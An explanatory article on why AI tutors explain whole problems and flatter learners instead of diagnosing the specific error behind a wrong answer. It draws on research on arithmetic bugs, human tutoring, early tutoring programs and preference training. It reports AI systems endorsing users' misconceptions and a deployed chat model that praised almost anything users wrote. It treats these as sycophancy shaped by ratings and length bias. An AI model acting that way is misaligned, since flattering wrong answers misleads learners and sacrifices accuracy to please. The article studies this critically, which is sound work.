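# Sycophancy and over-explanation in AI tutors: why they explain the whole problem instead of diagnosing a learner's error

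## What it means to diagnose an error, and what AI tutors do instead

AI tutors are conversational programs that run on large language models and help students with schoolwork. They include teaching products, like Khan Academy's Khanmigo, and general chatbots when students ask them homework questions. When a student gives a wrong answer, these systems mostly explain how to do the problem. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) classed more than 95% of the replies that students got in one university course as explaining or solving. A tutor can also begin by diagnosing the error, which means working out the specific slip, mistaken rule or mistaken belief that produced the wrong answer.

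Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45. The correct answer is 35, and at least two different errors lead to 45. The pupil may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top, getting 7 − 2 = 5 in the ones and 5 − 1 = 4 in the tens. Or the pupil may borrow a ten to get 12 − 7 = 5 in the ones but leave the 5 in the tens column unchanged, which again gives 4. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists both among subtraction errors collected from schoolchildren, with 81 − 38 = 57 as an example of the first and 62 − 44 = 28 as an example of the second.

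The two errors give the same answer here because the ones digits, 7 and 2, differ by five. The first error puts the difference between the ones digits in the answer, and the second puts ten minus that difference. If the ones digits differed by any other amount, the two errors would give different answers.

| Problem | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing the tens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
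| 52 − 17 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 54 − 28 | 34 | 36 | 26 |
| 67 − 24 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

In the last row nothing needs borrowing, so a pupil with either error gets full marks. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) pointed out early on, in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, that a student may hold several misconceptions and still get a particular problem right.

Here are three invented replies to the pupil who wrote 45. The first is: "You can't take 7 from 2, so borrow a ten. The 5 becomes 4 and the 2 becomes 12. Then 12 − 7 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3, so the answer is 35." This is correct, but it is a generic explanation, meaning one that would be the same whatever error the pupil had made. It may help, since it happens to include the step that the second kind of pupil leaves out. But the tutor has learned nothing about this pupil, who can copy the 35 and move on.

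The second reply is "Lovely neat work, and well done for remembering to borrow!" Again the tutor learns nothing, and the pupil is now surer of 45. If the pupil was taking smaller digits from larger ones, the tutor has praised them for borrowing when they didn't.

The third is "Before we look at that one, could you try 54 − 28 and tell me what you do in the ones column?" If the pupil answers 34 or 36, the tutor has a good idea which error to work on. If the pupil answers 26, the 45 was probably carelessness. The question takes a turn before any teaching happens, but it gives the tutor grounds for choosing what to say next.

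It matters which error it is, because the two pupils are missing different things. In Brown and VanLehn's account, the first has no working rule for borrowing, gets stuck at a column where the top digit is too small, and swaps the digits to get past it. The second never gets stuck, because the procedure carries on with one step missing. So the first pupil needs to learn what borrowing is, while the second needs to see that the borrowed ten has to come from somewhere.

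### Guessing from one answer

Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, give a short mathematical argument that even a clever tutor cannot skip the question and work out the error by thinking harder about the 45. If the most likely cause, given the problem and the answer, has probability *p*, then any method of guessing from those two facts alone will be wrong at least 1 − *p* of the time. If the two subtraction errors are equally common and nothing else produces 45, a tutor guessing this way will be wrong half the time. A language model can write pages of reasoning before it replies, but reasoning that draws only on the problem and the answer adds no information about this student. Knowing which error is more common helps, but *p* already accounts for this. New information has to come from the student's working, past answers or next answer.

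Xu and Yu give an example from algebra. A student who writes (−2)² = −4 may have squared the 2 and kept the minus sign, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Trying (−3)² separates the two, since the first rule gives −9 and the second −6. Their work is theoretical and reports no diagnostic accuracy, and no one has yet measured how often such coincidences occur in real schoolwork. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) also note that students reach the same wrong answer by different routes, and argue that feedback should address the route. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of misconceptions that can still produce right answers, treats the ambiguity as a property of the evidence and similarly recommends a targeted follow-up over a forced diagnosis.

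The follow-up problem also has to be chosen carefully. Xu and Yu point out that (−2)³ would be a poor choice, because a student who misplaces the minus sign still gets the correct answer, −8, and seems to have overcome the error. Brown and colleagues watched teachers be misled in this way in BUGGY, a computer game in which players had to find the error planted in a computerised pupil. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13, tried two similar problems, and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit back into the column it came from, so that 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. That fitted every answer so far. On the next problem, 21 + 39, the team's theory gives 51, but the pupil answered 15, the sum of all the digits. If the team had started tutoring when it first felt sure, it would have tried to correct an error the pupil did not have.

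### Slips and misconceptions

A misconception is a stable wrong belief or procedure that produces predictable errors. Researchers who study arithmetic call the procedural kind a "bug", which VanLehn describes in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* as a small, local misconception. A slip is a one-off mistake, such as when a pupil borrowing in subtraction knows that the 5 should become a 4 but forgets to cross it out. The two can look identical in a single answer. Brown and VanLehn therefore attributed a bug to a pupil only if it reproduced the pupil's answers to an entire test, digit for digit.

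The standard guards against seeing patterns in noise, but it is also easy to miss a real pattern. Brown and colleagues describe a boy who, whenever a column came to ten or more, wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units. For much of a school year, his teacher believed his arithmetic was random. In one word problem, he correctly set up 2,975 + 1,828 but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the final number and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

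Slips and misconceptions call for different replies. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) sketches a system that estimates whether an error is a slip or a misconception. If it is probably a slip, the system gives light encouragement and asks the student what they would change. If the student probably hasn't mastered the skill, the system first asks a question like "Can you walk through how you got that answer?" and then chooses a remedy.

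Diagnosis has a serious limit. Programs that diagnosed subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed, according to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992). Some of those children may have been following rules that the programs didn't include. Others may have had no stable rule, in which case a tutor that always names one will make it up.

### How much help, and when

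Scaffolding is temporary support, such as a hint or a smaller sub-question, that lets a student do the next step. For 52 − 17, a tutor might say, "Look at the ones column. Can you take 7 from 2?" The word comes from a 1976 article by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross about a tutor helping a child to build a wooden pyramid puzzle. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) stresses two features of the original idea. The helper removes the support once the child can manage, and works from a tacit estimate of what the child can do alone, so scaffolding already involves a little diagnosis.

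Over-help is doing more of the student's thinking than the moment requires; some studies call it over-scaffolding or over-assistance. Its plainest form is answer handover, in which the tutor states the solution or the decisive step. (Many papers call this leakage.)

Socratic tutoring guides a student to the answer with questions instead of explanations, but it can also fail to diagnose the error. For 52 − 17, a tutor might ask "What is 12 − 7?", then "What is left of the 5 once we borrow?", then "So what is 4 − 1?", and arrive at 35 without discovering what the pupil had done wrong. Those questions are as generic as the explanation they replace. Vanacore and colleagues report that expert human tutors often use subtler cues that let students correct the error themselves, and help more directly when students are stuck.

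Choosing between giving and withholding help is hard because help moves the student through the current problem but can take away the work they would learn from. Without it, the student has to do that work and may flounder. Koedinger and Aleven named this trade-off the assistance dilemma in 2007. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) describe chat models as resolving it only by giving help.

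Explaining the whole problem is sometimes right. A pupil who has never heard of borrowing in subtraction will not discover it through hints, and may need a clear worked explanation. But if the pupil knows the method and just slipped, a nudge is enough and a six-step explanation would waste time. The right amount of help depends on what the pupil understands, so the objection is mainly to tutors explaining before they have found that out.

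### How a chat model is made

A chat model is trained in three rounds. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up language, facts and a good deal of mathematics. Developers then train it on example dialogues so that it responds to a user instead of just continuing the text. Finally, preference training adjusts the model towards replies that raters prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies, and then use those scores to train the chat model. None of these rounds trains the model to teach unless developers design it to. Macina and colleagues, and Perczel, Chow and Demszky in *TeachLM* (2025), suspect that models rush to answer because this process rewards complete and immediately useful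 replies.

### Four behaviours that run together

People who complain that an AI tutor "just explains everything" can mean several things, which studies measure separately. Length is the easiest to measure but probably the least informative, because over-help means doing the pupil's thinking, however many words that takes. A reply of just "35" does all of the pupil's work, while a long reply may contain one small hint and a lot of encouragement.

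A tutor can leave the work with the pupil without asking a question, for example by saying "Check your tens column." It can also ask a question that fails to reveal the error, since a pupil can answer yes to "Does that make sense?" and still be mistaken. A prompt helps with diagnosis if the pupil's response could change what the tutor does next.

A tutor can also agree with a wrong claim. This is the central case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the cost of accuracy. Praising the pupil's answer of 45 is brief, and it neither gives away the solution nor helps the pupil. A full explanation of borrowing contradicts the pupil, so under this narrow definition a tutor that over-explains is not being sycophantic. Perczel and colleagues use the word more broadly, for putting compliance ahead of pedagogy, and in that sense a finished solution may please as much as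 a compliment does. Both habits may come from preference training, but that needs to be tested, and calling both "sycophancy" would assume a shared cause without evidence.

Macina and colleagues treat most of these separately in the reward they use to train a tutor. Long replies reduce the reward. The tutor loses the reward if it gives away the solution or if it confirms a student's mistake, which a separate check on factual correctness covers. The reward has no term for asking questions.

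### What the evidence has to settle

Whether researchers find this behaviour depends partly on whether they read records of real students or test the tutor on a simulated student, a language model that stands in for the learner. Simulation is inexpensive and repeatable, but a model playing a confused ten-year-old may not reproduce a real child's confusion and may be more cooperative. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) objects that benchmarks for tutors assume a real conversation, in which both sides want to resolve the student's difficulty. A student with a deadline, for example, may only want the answer.

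If models do explain first, they may be unable to tell one subtraction error from another, or they may be able to when asked but not do it by default. Better instructions might fix the second problem but would do little for the first. Noticing a mistake and naming the misconception behind it are also separate skills. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), the model that was best at one was worst at the other. With 52 − 17, no model can reliably name the error from the answer alone, so the test should be whether it asks the learner for more information.

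A chat model could learn to over-explain from preference training, but also from its pretraining text, which is full of questions followed by answers. Preference training would be a more likely cause if over-explanation increased when developers trained the model on raters' preferences, or decreased when they rewarded something else.

None of this shows that generic explanations harm learning. Students may learn well from them, and only experiments with learners can show whether they do. Success during practice is a poor measure of learning, because a student who can see the solution will get the problem right. A better measure is near transfer, which means solving a new problem that needs the same method without the tutor, such as 71 − 34 after practice on 52 − 17. Researchers compare such effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow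 a bell curve, an improvement of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

The last question is whether anyone can change the behaviour by instructing the model differently, building a product that forces a diagnostic step, or retraining the model. A change in the tutor's manner is easy to mistake for success, because a tutor that asks three questions before every explanation will look much more like a good teacher but may still fail to identify why the pupil wrote 45.

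## How human tutors and earlier tutoring programs handled errors

Researchers have been recording human tutors since the 1980s, and most of the tutors they recorded did not diagnose a pupil's error and address its cause. People who complain that AI tutors explain too soon often have in mind a human tutor who would do this.

In his 1987 study, Ralph Putnam initially assumed that a teacher forms a detailed model of what a pupil knows and gets wrong, then repairs the errors. He had six experienced teachers each tutor one real pupil and five simulated ones in adding whole numbers. His assumption described their tutoring poorly. Each teacher moved through what Putnam called a curriculum script, a loosely ordered set of skills and concepts to cover, with activities for teaching them. Diagnosis was not their main goal. The sample was small, and most of the pupils were simulated. But the teachers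 worked with one pupil at a time, so the usual reason for not tracking a child's thinking, that a teacher has a whole class to track, did not apply.

### What tutors do after a wrong answer

Putnam's teachers were experienced, but most tutors in schools are older pupils, volunteers or assistants. Graesser, Person and Magliano (1995) studied such ordinary tutors in *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring*. They analysed 44 usable one-hour recordings of three graduate students tutoring undergraduates on research methods, and 22 sessions in which ten high-school students tutored 13 seventh-graders struggling with algebra. The algebra tutors had about nine hours of experience on average and usually had the pupil's exam paper in front of them, with the wrong answers marked.

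Scripts dominated here too, accounting for 67% of the topics, examples and questions in research methods and 79% in algebra. Only 3% of what the tutors contributed went towards correcting the bugs and misconceptions behind errors. That figure is lower than it sounds, because much of a session contains no error to correct. It is more telling to look only at what tutors did when a student had just said something wrong:

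| Tutor's response to a wrong contribution | How often |
|---|---|
| Supplied a correct answer | 38% |
| Gave a hint | 28% |
| Began a lengthy explanation or solution | 25% |
| Acknowledged the error directly | 24% |
| Asked a question to steer towards the answer | 19% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a tutor could do several of these at once. The most common response is answer handover, which Graesser and colleagues call "splicing". The tutor gives the right answer and moves on, often without mentioning that the student's answer was wrong. For example, one tutor pointed to a bar graph and asked what it was called, and the student said "a histogram". The tutor replied that this was all right, "or a bar graph". The student may well have left thinking that the two terms mean the same thing.

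Splicing is one of several tutoring moves that Graesser and colleagues listed. A tutor can also "pump" the student for more ("uh-huh", "tell me more"), pause so that the student fills in a missing word, or sum up at the end. The tutors were more patient with vague answers than with wrong ones. After a vague answer, they gave a completely correct one themselves only 8% of the time. When they pumped the student, the student produced one 26% of the time, so a short prompt was sometimes enough to show that a student knew more than they had first said.

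The recordings also show something close to sycophancy. When a student's contribution was wrong, tutors gave positive feedback 31% of the time and negative feedback 24% of the time. They often corrected the content anyway, but without saying they were correcting it. Graesser and colleagues attribute this to politeness, since people avoid disagreement and embarrassment in conversation, which makes it harder for a tutor to say "no, that's wrong." Some gentleness may be justified, because a student who hears constant corrections may lose heart. But the finding suggests that rewards from raters may not be the only reason AI models approve of wrong answers. Models could also pick up the habit from human conversation in their training text.

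### How well tutors judge what a student understands

The evidence suggests that tutors failed to see what was wrong, rather than seeing it and choosing not to dwell on it. When the tutors studied by Graesser and colleagues checked understanding at the end of an exchange, 92% of the time they just asked whether the student understood. The replies were almost useless. Students who ended the course with an A said yes 46% of the time, compared with 62% of those with a B and 61% of those with a C, and better students more often admitted to not understanding. One algebra pupil told the tutor twice that word problems were no trouble, but when the tutor tried one anyway, the pupil said, "I can't write the equations."

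Students' answers to real questions were a better guide. The share of a student's answers that were wrong, vague or missing had a correlation of −0.52 with exam scores, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. The tutors asked 104 questions an hour, so they had plenty of this evidence, but they mostly used it to help move the student toward a complete answer.

*Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997) examined this question, and the same researchers returned to it in 2004. Their student tutors overestimated how much their pupils understood correctly and underestimated how much they misunderstood. This bias makes diagnosis unlikely to start, because a tutor who doesn't suspect a false belief has no reason to ask about it. Teaching experience helps up to a point. When 21 teachers and 25 students tutored people on the human circulatory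 system, the teachers judged more accurately how many concepts a learner would know. But a tutor can know that a pupil has grasped six ideas out of ten without knowing what the pupil believes about the other four.

### Whether expert tutors are different

Ordinary tutors may be bad at the job, in which case we can learn little about good tutoring from their habits. In *Tutoring Techniques in Algebra*, McArthur, Stasz and Zmuidzinas (1991) videotaped expert teachers and analysed the sessions in enough detail to try to model the teachers' reasoning. They describe the experts as intelligent planners and problem solvers. Graesser and colleagues, who draw on this work, say that such tutors keep revising their plan during a session, but that even skilled tutors rarely identify and repair the misconception behind an error.

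The strongest evidence for the ideal comes from the psychologists Mark Lepper and Maria Woolverton, who studied especially effective tutors. *Help Wanted* (2017), a post on the American Mathematical Society's blog, describes several of their findings. The best tutors preferred questions and hints to quick answers, and more often asked students to explain their reasoning. They also distinguished between productive errors, which students can correct themselves, and nonproductive ones, which the tutor should correct at once.

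Sorting errors this way takes skill, but it requires a less precise judgement than diagnosis. If a pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45, the tutor has to predict whether the pupil will spot the mistake on a second look, but doesn't have to know which of the two subtraction errors produced the answer. Not all successful tutors hold back. Merrill, Reiser and colleagues (1994), in *Tutoring*, recorded students learning the programming language LISP with a tutor, and concluded that the tutors succeeded by taking a very active role in leading the problem solving.

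"Expert" is also an imprecise term. In a review of studies of human tutoring, VanLehn uses it for someone who knows the subject and has considerably more tutoring experience than a novice. Tutoring experience is easy to measure, but it doesn't guarantee skill in finding errors, particularly if a tutor has spent years splicing in correct answers and asking "okay?" without getting complaints.

Tutoring helps students even so. In the studies that Graesser and colleagues cite, tutored students outperformed students in ordinary classrooms by 0.4 to 2.3 standard deviations, mostly with tutors who had little training. An earlier analysis of 52 tutoring studies found no significant relation between how much training tutors had and how much their students learned. So tutoring can work without much diagnosis. Graesser and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from solving problems together and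 talking through explanations, which happen much less in classrooms. These results don't rule out a further benefit from diagnosis, because hardly any of these tutors were doing it.

### Programs that modelled the error

Computer scientists were meanwhile trying to automate diagnosis, which human tutors managed without. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted a program that would explain why a student was making a mistake as well as mark it wrong. Their system, BUGGY, ran the game in which teachers looked for the error planted in a computerised pupil.

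BUGGY treats a skill as a network of smaller procedures, any of which the program can replace with a faulty version. In simplified form, the procedures for subtraction include moving through the columns from the right, checking whether the top digit is big enough, borrowing if it isn't, reducing the next column by one, and taking one digit from the other. Replacing the step for subtracting a column with "take the smaller digit from the larger" gives a model of one pupil who wrote 45, and removing "reduce the next column by one" gives a model of the other. BUGGY can run each altered procedure on a whole test to see which one reproduces the pupil's answers.

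The idea is attractive because it treats a wrong answer as the correct output of a slightly wrong program. In a later chapter, Brown and VanLehn describe how their group used BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, to analyse thousands of students and build an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. But such a program can only find bugs in its catalogue, or combinations of them. A list of 100 bugs gives 4,950 possible pairs, so more than one may fit a student's answers on a short test. Brown and VanLehn called the catalogue an ad hoc theory. It described errors precisely but did not explain why children make these errors and not others, which their repair theory tried to do.

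Later tutoring systems analyzed errors while the student was still working on the problem. From the early 1980s, the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues built "cognitive tutors" for LISP, geometry and algebra. Each contains if-then rules that can generate correct steps and common missteps. The student enters the work one step at a time, and the program looks for a rule that would have produced that step. If it finds a correct rule, the student carries on, and if it finds a faulty one, the program can show a message that its developers wrote for that error. It also estimates which skills the student has mastered and uses this to choose further problems.

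A program that asks for each step has much less to infer about a pupil's error. Suppose two pupils both get 45 for 52 − 17. One types a 5 in the ones column without borrowing, while the other borrows first and goes wrong in the tens, so the program can tell the two errors apart before either pupil reaches 45.

However, such a system can give much of its help without diagnosing why the student got stuck. Because it can identify the next correct step, it can offer a prewritten hint about that step ("Look at the ones column"), then a more explicit one ("You need to borrow a ten"). A system can therefore do well with feedback on steps alone, even if it doesn't address misconceptions.

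### Does treating the particular error help?

In 1989, Derek Sleeman and colleagues tested whether diagnosing errors helped high-school algebra students. Nicolson's reply, *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (1992), describes their studies. Human tutors gave one group "model-based remediation", identifying the type of error each student had made and explaining why it was wrong. With another group, they ignored the type of error and retaught the correct procedure, which is effectively a generic explanation. Both groups did better than students who got no remediation, but neither did better than the other.

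Sleeman and colleagues concluded that when teaching mainly covers rules and procedures, reteaching seems to work as well as remediation aimed at the specific error. If so, a program that only explains the right method should teach these subjects as well as one that models the student. This result seriously challenges the assumption that diagnosis improves teaching. A plausible reason for it is that students who follow a full explanation closely may notice their faulty step without a tutor pointing it out.

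Nicolson thought the comparison had been too crude. His arithmetic program for schoolchildren, SUMIT, could recognise up to 20 bugs in each of the four operations, and he could switch off its diagnostic messages. He split a class of nine-year-olds into two groups matched on a written subtraction test, and gave each child two half-hour sessions with the messages either on or off. The children then took an equivalent test on paper, without the program.

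The group with diagnosis improved by 0.75 SD and the other group by 0.30 SD, but with about 11 children in each group the difference was not statistically significant. Bugs in the children's answers did fall significantly more in the diagnostic group once Nicolson excluded children who had scored 29 or 30 out of 30 at the start. Most of the effect came from a few weak pupils, including one who went from 5 out of 30 to full marks. Nicolson stresses that this was one task in one school.

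The two versions also differed in timing, although he describes them as identical apart from the diagnosis. After a mistake in addition, for example, the diagnostic version might display "Remember to add in the 1 you've carried from the units". The standard version sounded a warning tone and gave the message "Bad luck, please try again". It explained the correct method only if the child asked or had made three errors on the same sum. So children in the diagnostic group found out sooner what to do. A reminder to add the carried 1 would help almost anyone stuck at that step, whatever the cause, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of diagnosing the error from the benefit of getting a hint sooner.

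Still, Nicolson's suggestions about why his result differed from Sleeman's are sensible. SUMIT's messages took seconds to read, whereas the algebra tutors' remediation was lengthy and left less time for teaching the right method. SUMIT's bug list also came from many mistakes children had made with an earlier version of the program, so its diagnoses probably fitted the errors well. Stronger pupils, who mostly make slips, may need only a signal that something is wrong, but weaker pupils given only that signal may invent a new faulty rule to get past it. If he is right, diagnosis helps when it is quick and accurate and the learner can't find the mistake alone. Averaging results over a class in which most errors are slips could hide this benefit.

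### How the programs compared with people

In 2011, VanLehn reviewed the field's experiments. Many researchers believed that tutoring improves as the interaction becomes more fine-grained. VanLehn (2012) illustrates the levels in slides on the review. In answer-based tutoring, the student solves the problem on paper and enters only the result. In step-based tutoring, the program responds to each line of the solution. In substep-based tutoring, it also asks about the reasoning behind a line. A human tutor can go into as much detail as the conversation allows, so on this view human tutoring should be the most effective.

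The review found that step-based tutoring systems were about as effective as human tutors. Compared with students who learned the same content without tutoring, those with human tutors gained 0.79 SD, those with step-based systems 0.76 and those with answer-based systems 0.31, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a teaching page that summarises the results. Those gains would take an average student to about the 79th, 78th and 62nd percentiles. Going from answers to steps helps a good deal, but going finer than steps seems to add little. VanLehn (2011) calls this pattern the interaction plateau in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, a keynote talk on intelligent tutoring systems (ITS). A later experiment with biology students also found similar gains, 0.71 SD for a tutoring program and 0.66 for human tutors. One to two weeks afterwards,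 the gains had fallen to 0.36 and 0.39.

Human tutors can ask anything they like, yet they did no better than programs with prewritten hints. This plateau could be evidence against the value of diagnosis, or it could arise because human tutors seldom investigate errors, as the recordings suggest. We can't tell which from the review's averages, because the review compared kinds of tutoring and did not vary diagnosis while holding everything else constant. The averages do make it hard to claim that a tutor must understand a student's misconception before the student can learn much.

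### What to compare an AI tutor with

An AI tutor said to match human tutors may be matching people who give the answer after more than a third of errors and respond to wrong contributions with more praise than criticism. Scoring a model by how closely its replies resemble those of ordinary tutors would reward both habits, and training a model on their transcripts could teach them. Learning gains from human tutoring are also an unreliable benchmark, because they depend heavily on how schools run the tutoring. In one large urban district, maths and reading tutoring programmes between 2022 and 2024 produced no overall achievement gains, possibly because of problems with how the district ran them.

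An AI tutor may be able to diagnose errors where human tutors have found it too slow or too awkward, because a program doesn't get embarrassed and can compare a pupil's last 20 answers without losing track of the lesson. Pupils might not learn more as a result, and Sleeman's studies show how to test this fairly. The comparison group should get a clear generic explanation at the same point in the lesson and for about the same length of time, and both groups should then solve new problems alone. If the comparison group gets no help, the tutor's pupils could do better even if it misdiagnosed every error, because it also explained the method.

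## How training on human ratings favours long, complete answers

Several of the groups building AI tutors blame preference training for the tutors' habit of giving away answers. They reason that a rater judges each reply on its own, and that an explanation then looks better than a question. A question like "What did you do in the ones column?" helps only once the pupil has answered, and by then the rater has moved on to the next comparison. However, a language model could have learned the habit from human-written text alone, because human tutors give away answers too.

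The evidence for this account is uneven. Good experiments, mostly in general chat, link ratings to an answer's length and to its agreement with the user. The most direct experiment on whether preference training makes models ask fewer questions used emotional-support conversations. There is very little evidence from tutoring itself.

### Habits from before the ratings

Some of the tendency to answer comes from pretraining, before anyone rates a model's responses. Macina and colleagues, citing earlier work at Google, say that pretraining text leans heavily towards questions followed by their answers. People who post a subtraction problem on a web page usually go on to solve it, and rarely ask readers how they got their own answer. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, add that models lean towards carrying out instructions even without training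 to do so, probably because pretraining text contains so many articles in that style.

In the example dialogues used for the next round of training, the assistant asks few questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) searched UltraChat, a large public set of such dialogues, and found that the assistant asked a question in only 11.8% of samples. That figure includes any question, even a closing "Does that help?"

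### What OpenAI told its raters

Perczel and colleagues make the stronger claim that annotators are instructed to make replies as complete as possible in as few turns as possible. They cite Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. But the excerpt of the rating instructions printed in that paper gives nearly the opposite guidance. Its examples of helpful behaviour include asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing and not giving "overly long or rambling answers", and it doesn't mention the number of turns.

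The excerpt comes from the project's final evaluations, for which OpenAI changed its instructions. Raters labelling the training data had been told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the final evaluations reversed that order. The training instructions may therefore have favoured complete answers more strongly, but the paper doesn't show that they did. The replies that OpenAI's contractors wrote for the model to imitate were fairly short, averaging 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts that contractors had made up and 88 for prompts from customers.

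The paper better supports a weaker claim, that raters weren't judging how well replies taught. The instructions tell raters to decide borderline cases by asking which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant. OpenAI sorted its prompts into ten uses, such as brainstorming and summarising, and teaching was not one of them. In a breakdown of about 48,000 prompts, 45% asked the model to generate text and only 8% were chats. Raters also marked only 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, so they would rarely have seen a case where a clarifying question was the best reply. They might not have considered a pupil's "52 − 17 = 45" ambiguous, since the sum is clear and only the cause of the error is unclear.

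### A rating that comes too early

Even careful raters could end up discouraging questions, because of when they give their ratings. Reward models usually rely on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to learn from. The comparisons did not include what the user did next.

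Suppose a pupil has written 52 − 17 = 45, and the model can either explain borrowing or ask the pupil to try 54 − 28. Suppose also that the reward model has learned to score the explanation 0.7 and the question 0.3 (these scores are invented). The difference is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so raters would prefer the explanation only about three times in five.

Training can turn this mild preference into a nearly fixed habit. In the standard method, developers reward the model for high scores but penalise it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of giving A rather than B are the earlier odds multiplied by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a score lead of 0.4 multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. A model that used to explain half the time and ask half the time would then explain about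 98% of the time.

Suppose the score is instead the pupil's chance of solving the next problem alone, which is 0.8 after the question and the teaching that follows it, but 0.5 after the explanation. The question now scores 0.3 higher. With the same penalty, the model would ask it about 95% of the time, although the two replies haven't changed.

The calculation assumes the pupil answers the question, so it may overstate the delayed score. Suppose pupils who ignore the question have a 0.3 chance of solving the next problem. If a share *q* of pupils answer, the average chance after asking is 0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.5 only when *q* is above 0.4. If more than 60% of pupils would close the window instead of answering, explaining at once is better even when the measure is learning.

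Scoring a tutor on a student's later performance may also fail to discourage it from giving away solutions. Macina and colleagues trained tutors on how well a simulated student did on a new problem without seeing the tutor's words. When there was no separate rule against giving away the solution, the tutor still did so in 61% of dialogues. The simulated student gained as much as it did with the rule, so giving away the solution neither raised nor lowered the score.

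The early-rating argument also assumes that raters don't look ahead. An experienced teacher may see that a question is worth asking and rate it highly before the pupil answers.

### Length

A reward model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices, including things the raters weren't consciously judging. Complete answers tend to be longer than incomplete ones, so the model can use length as a proxy for completeness. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that most of the improvement in reward during training came from longer replies, across three sets of preference data. When they trained models to maximise length alone, they reproduced most of the gains that training on the learned reward had produced in quality comparisons.

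The second result is more worrying because it means the judges in those comparisons also favoured length. Benchmark designers have since tried to correct for this. For example, the 2024 paper "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" added a new score to AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test of chat models. The score estimates which reply would have won if both had been the same length.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model label each message in samples from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Three of the researchers compared its labels with their own on a small sample. In 45% of their messages, the AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, such as a plan for writing a story as well as the story. In a third collection, where people played the assistant, they did this in 5% of their messages. The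 tasks differed between collections, so the ratio is approximate, but the different tasks probably don't explain the whole ninefold gap.

A bias towards length only partly explains why a tutor gives the solution away, because a model could get the same reward for length with a long string of hints. In practice, long answers usually include the solution, since the easiest way to write 200 useful-looking words about 52 − 17 is to work through it.

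### Agreement

The evidence that ratings favour agreement is older and stronger than the evidence about questions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. They used a language model to label each reply for features such as whether it was truthful, well written or in line with the user's views, then tested which features predicted the reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors.

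They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, on common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it scored a reply that endorsed the user's misconception above one that merely said the user was wrong. The sycophantic reply came out ahead much less often when the correction also explained why the user was wrong. The work wasn't designed to test tutoring, but if a bare "no, that's not right" scores badly, training on those scores would favour adding an explanation when a model contradicts a pupil. The same ratings could then encourage both flattery and over-explanation.

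More recent work has confirmed that people like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed personal conflicts with chatbots. They rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again, even though the replies made them less willing to repair the conflict. Personal conflicts are very different from subtraction problems, but this account depends on the same pattern, in which people rate a reply highly even though it later does harm.

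OpenAI saw something similar in a live product. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the automatic tests and the trials with users had gone well.

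OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which is essentially the complaint that ratings come too early. But the company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's flattery. OpenAI did not report whether the model also asked fewer questions or gave away more solutions.

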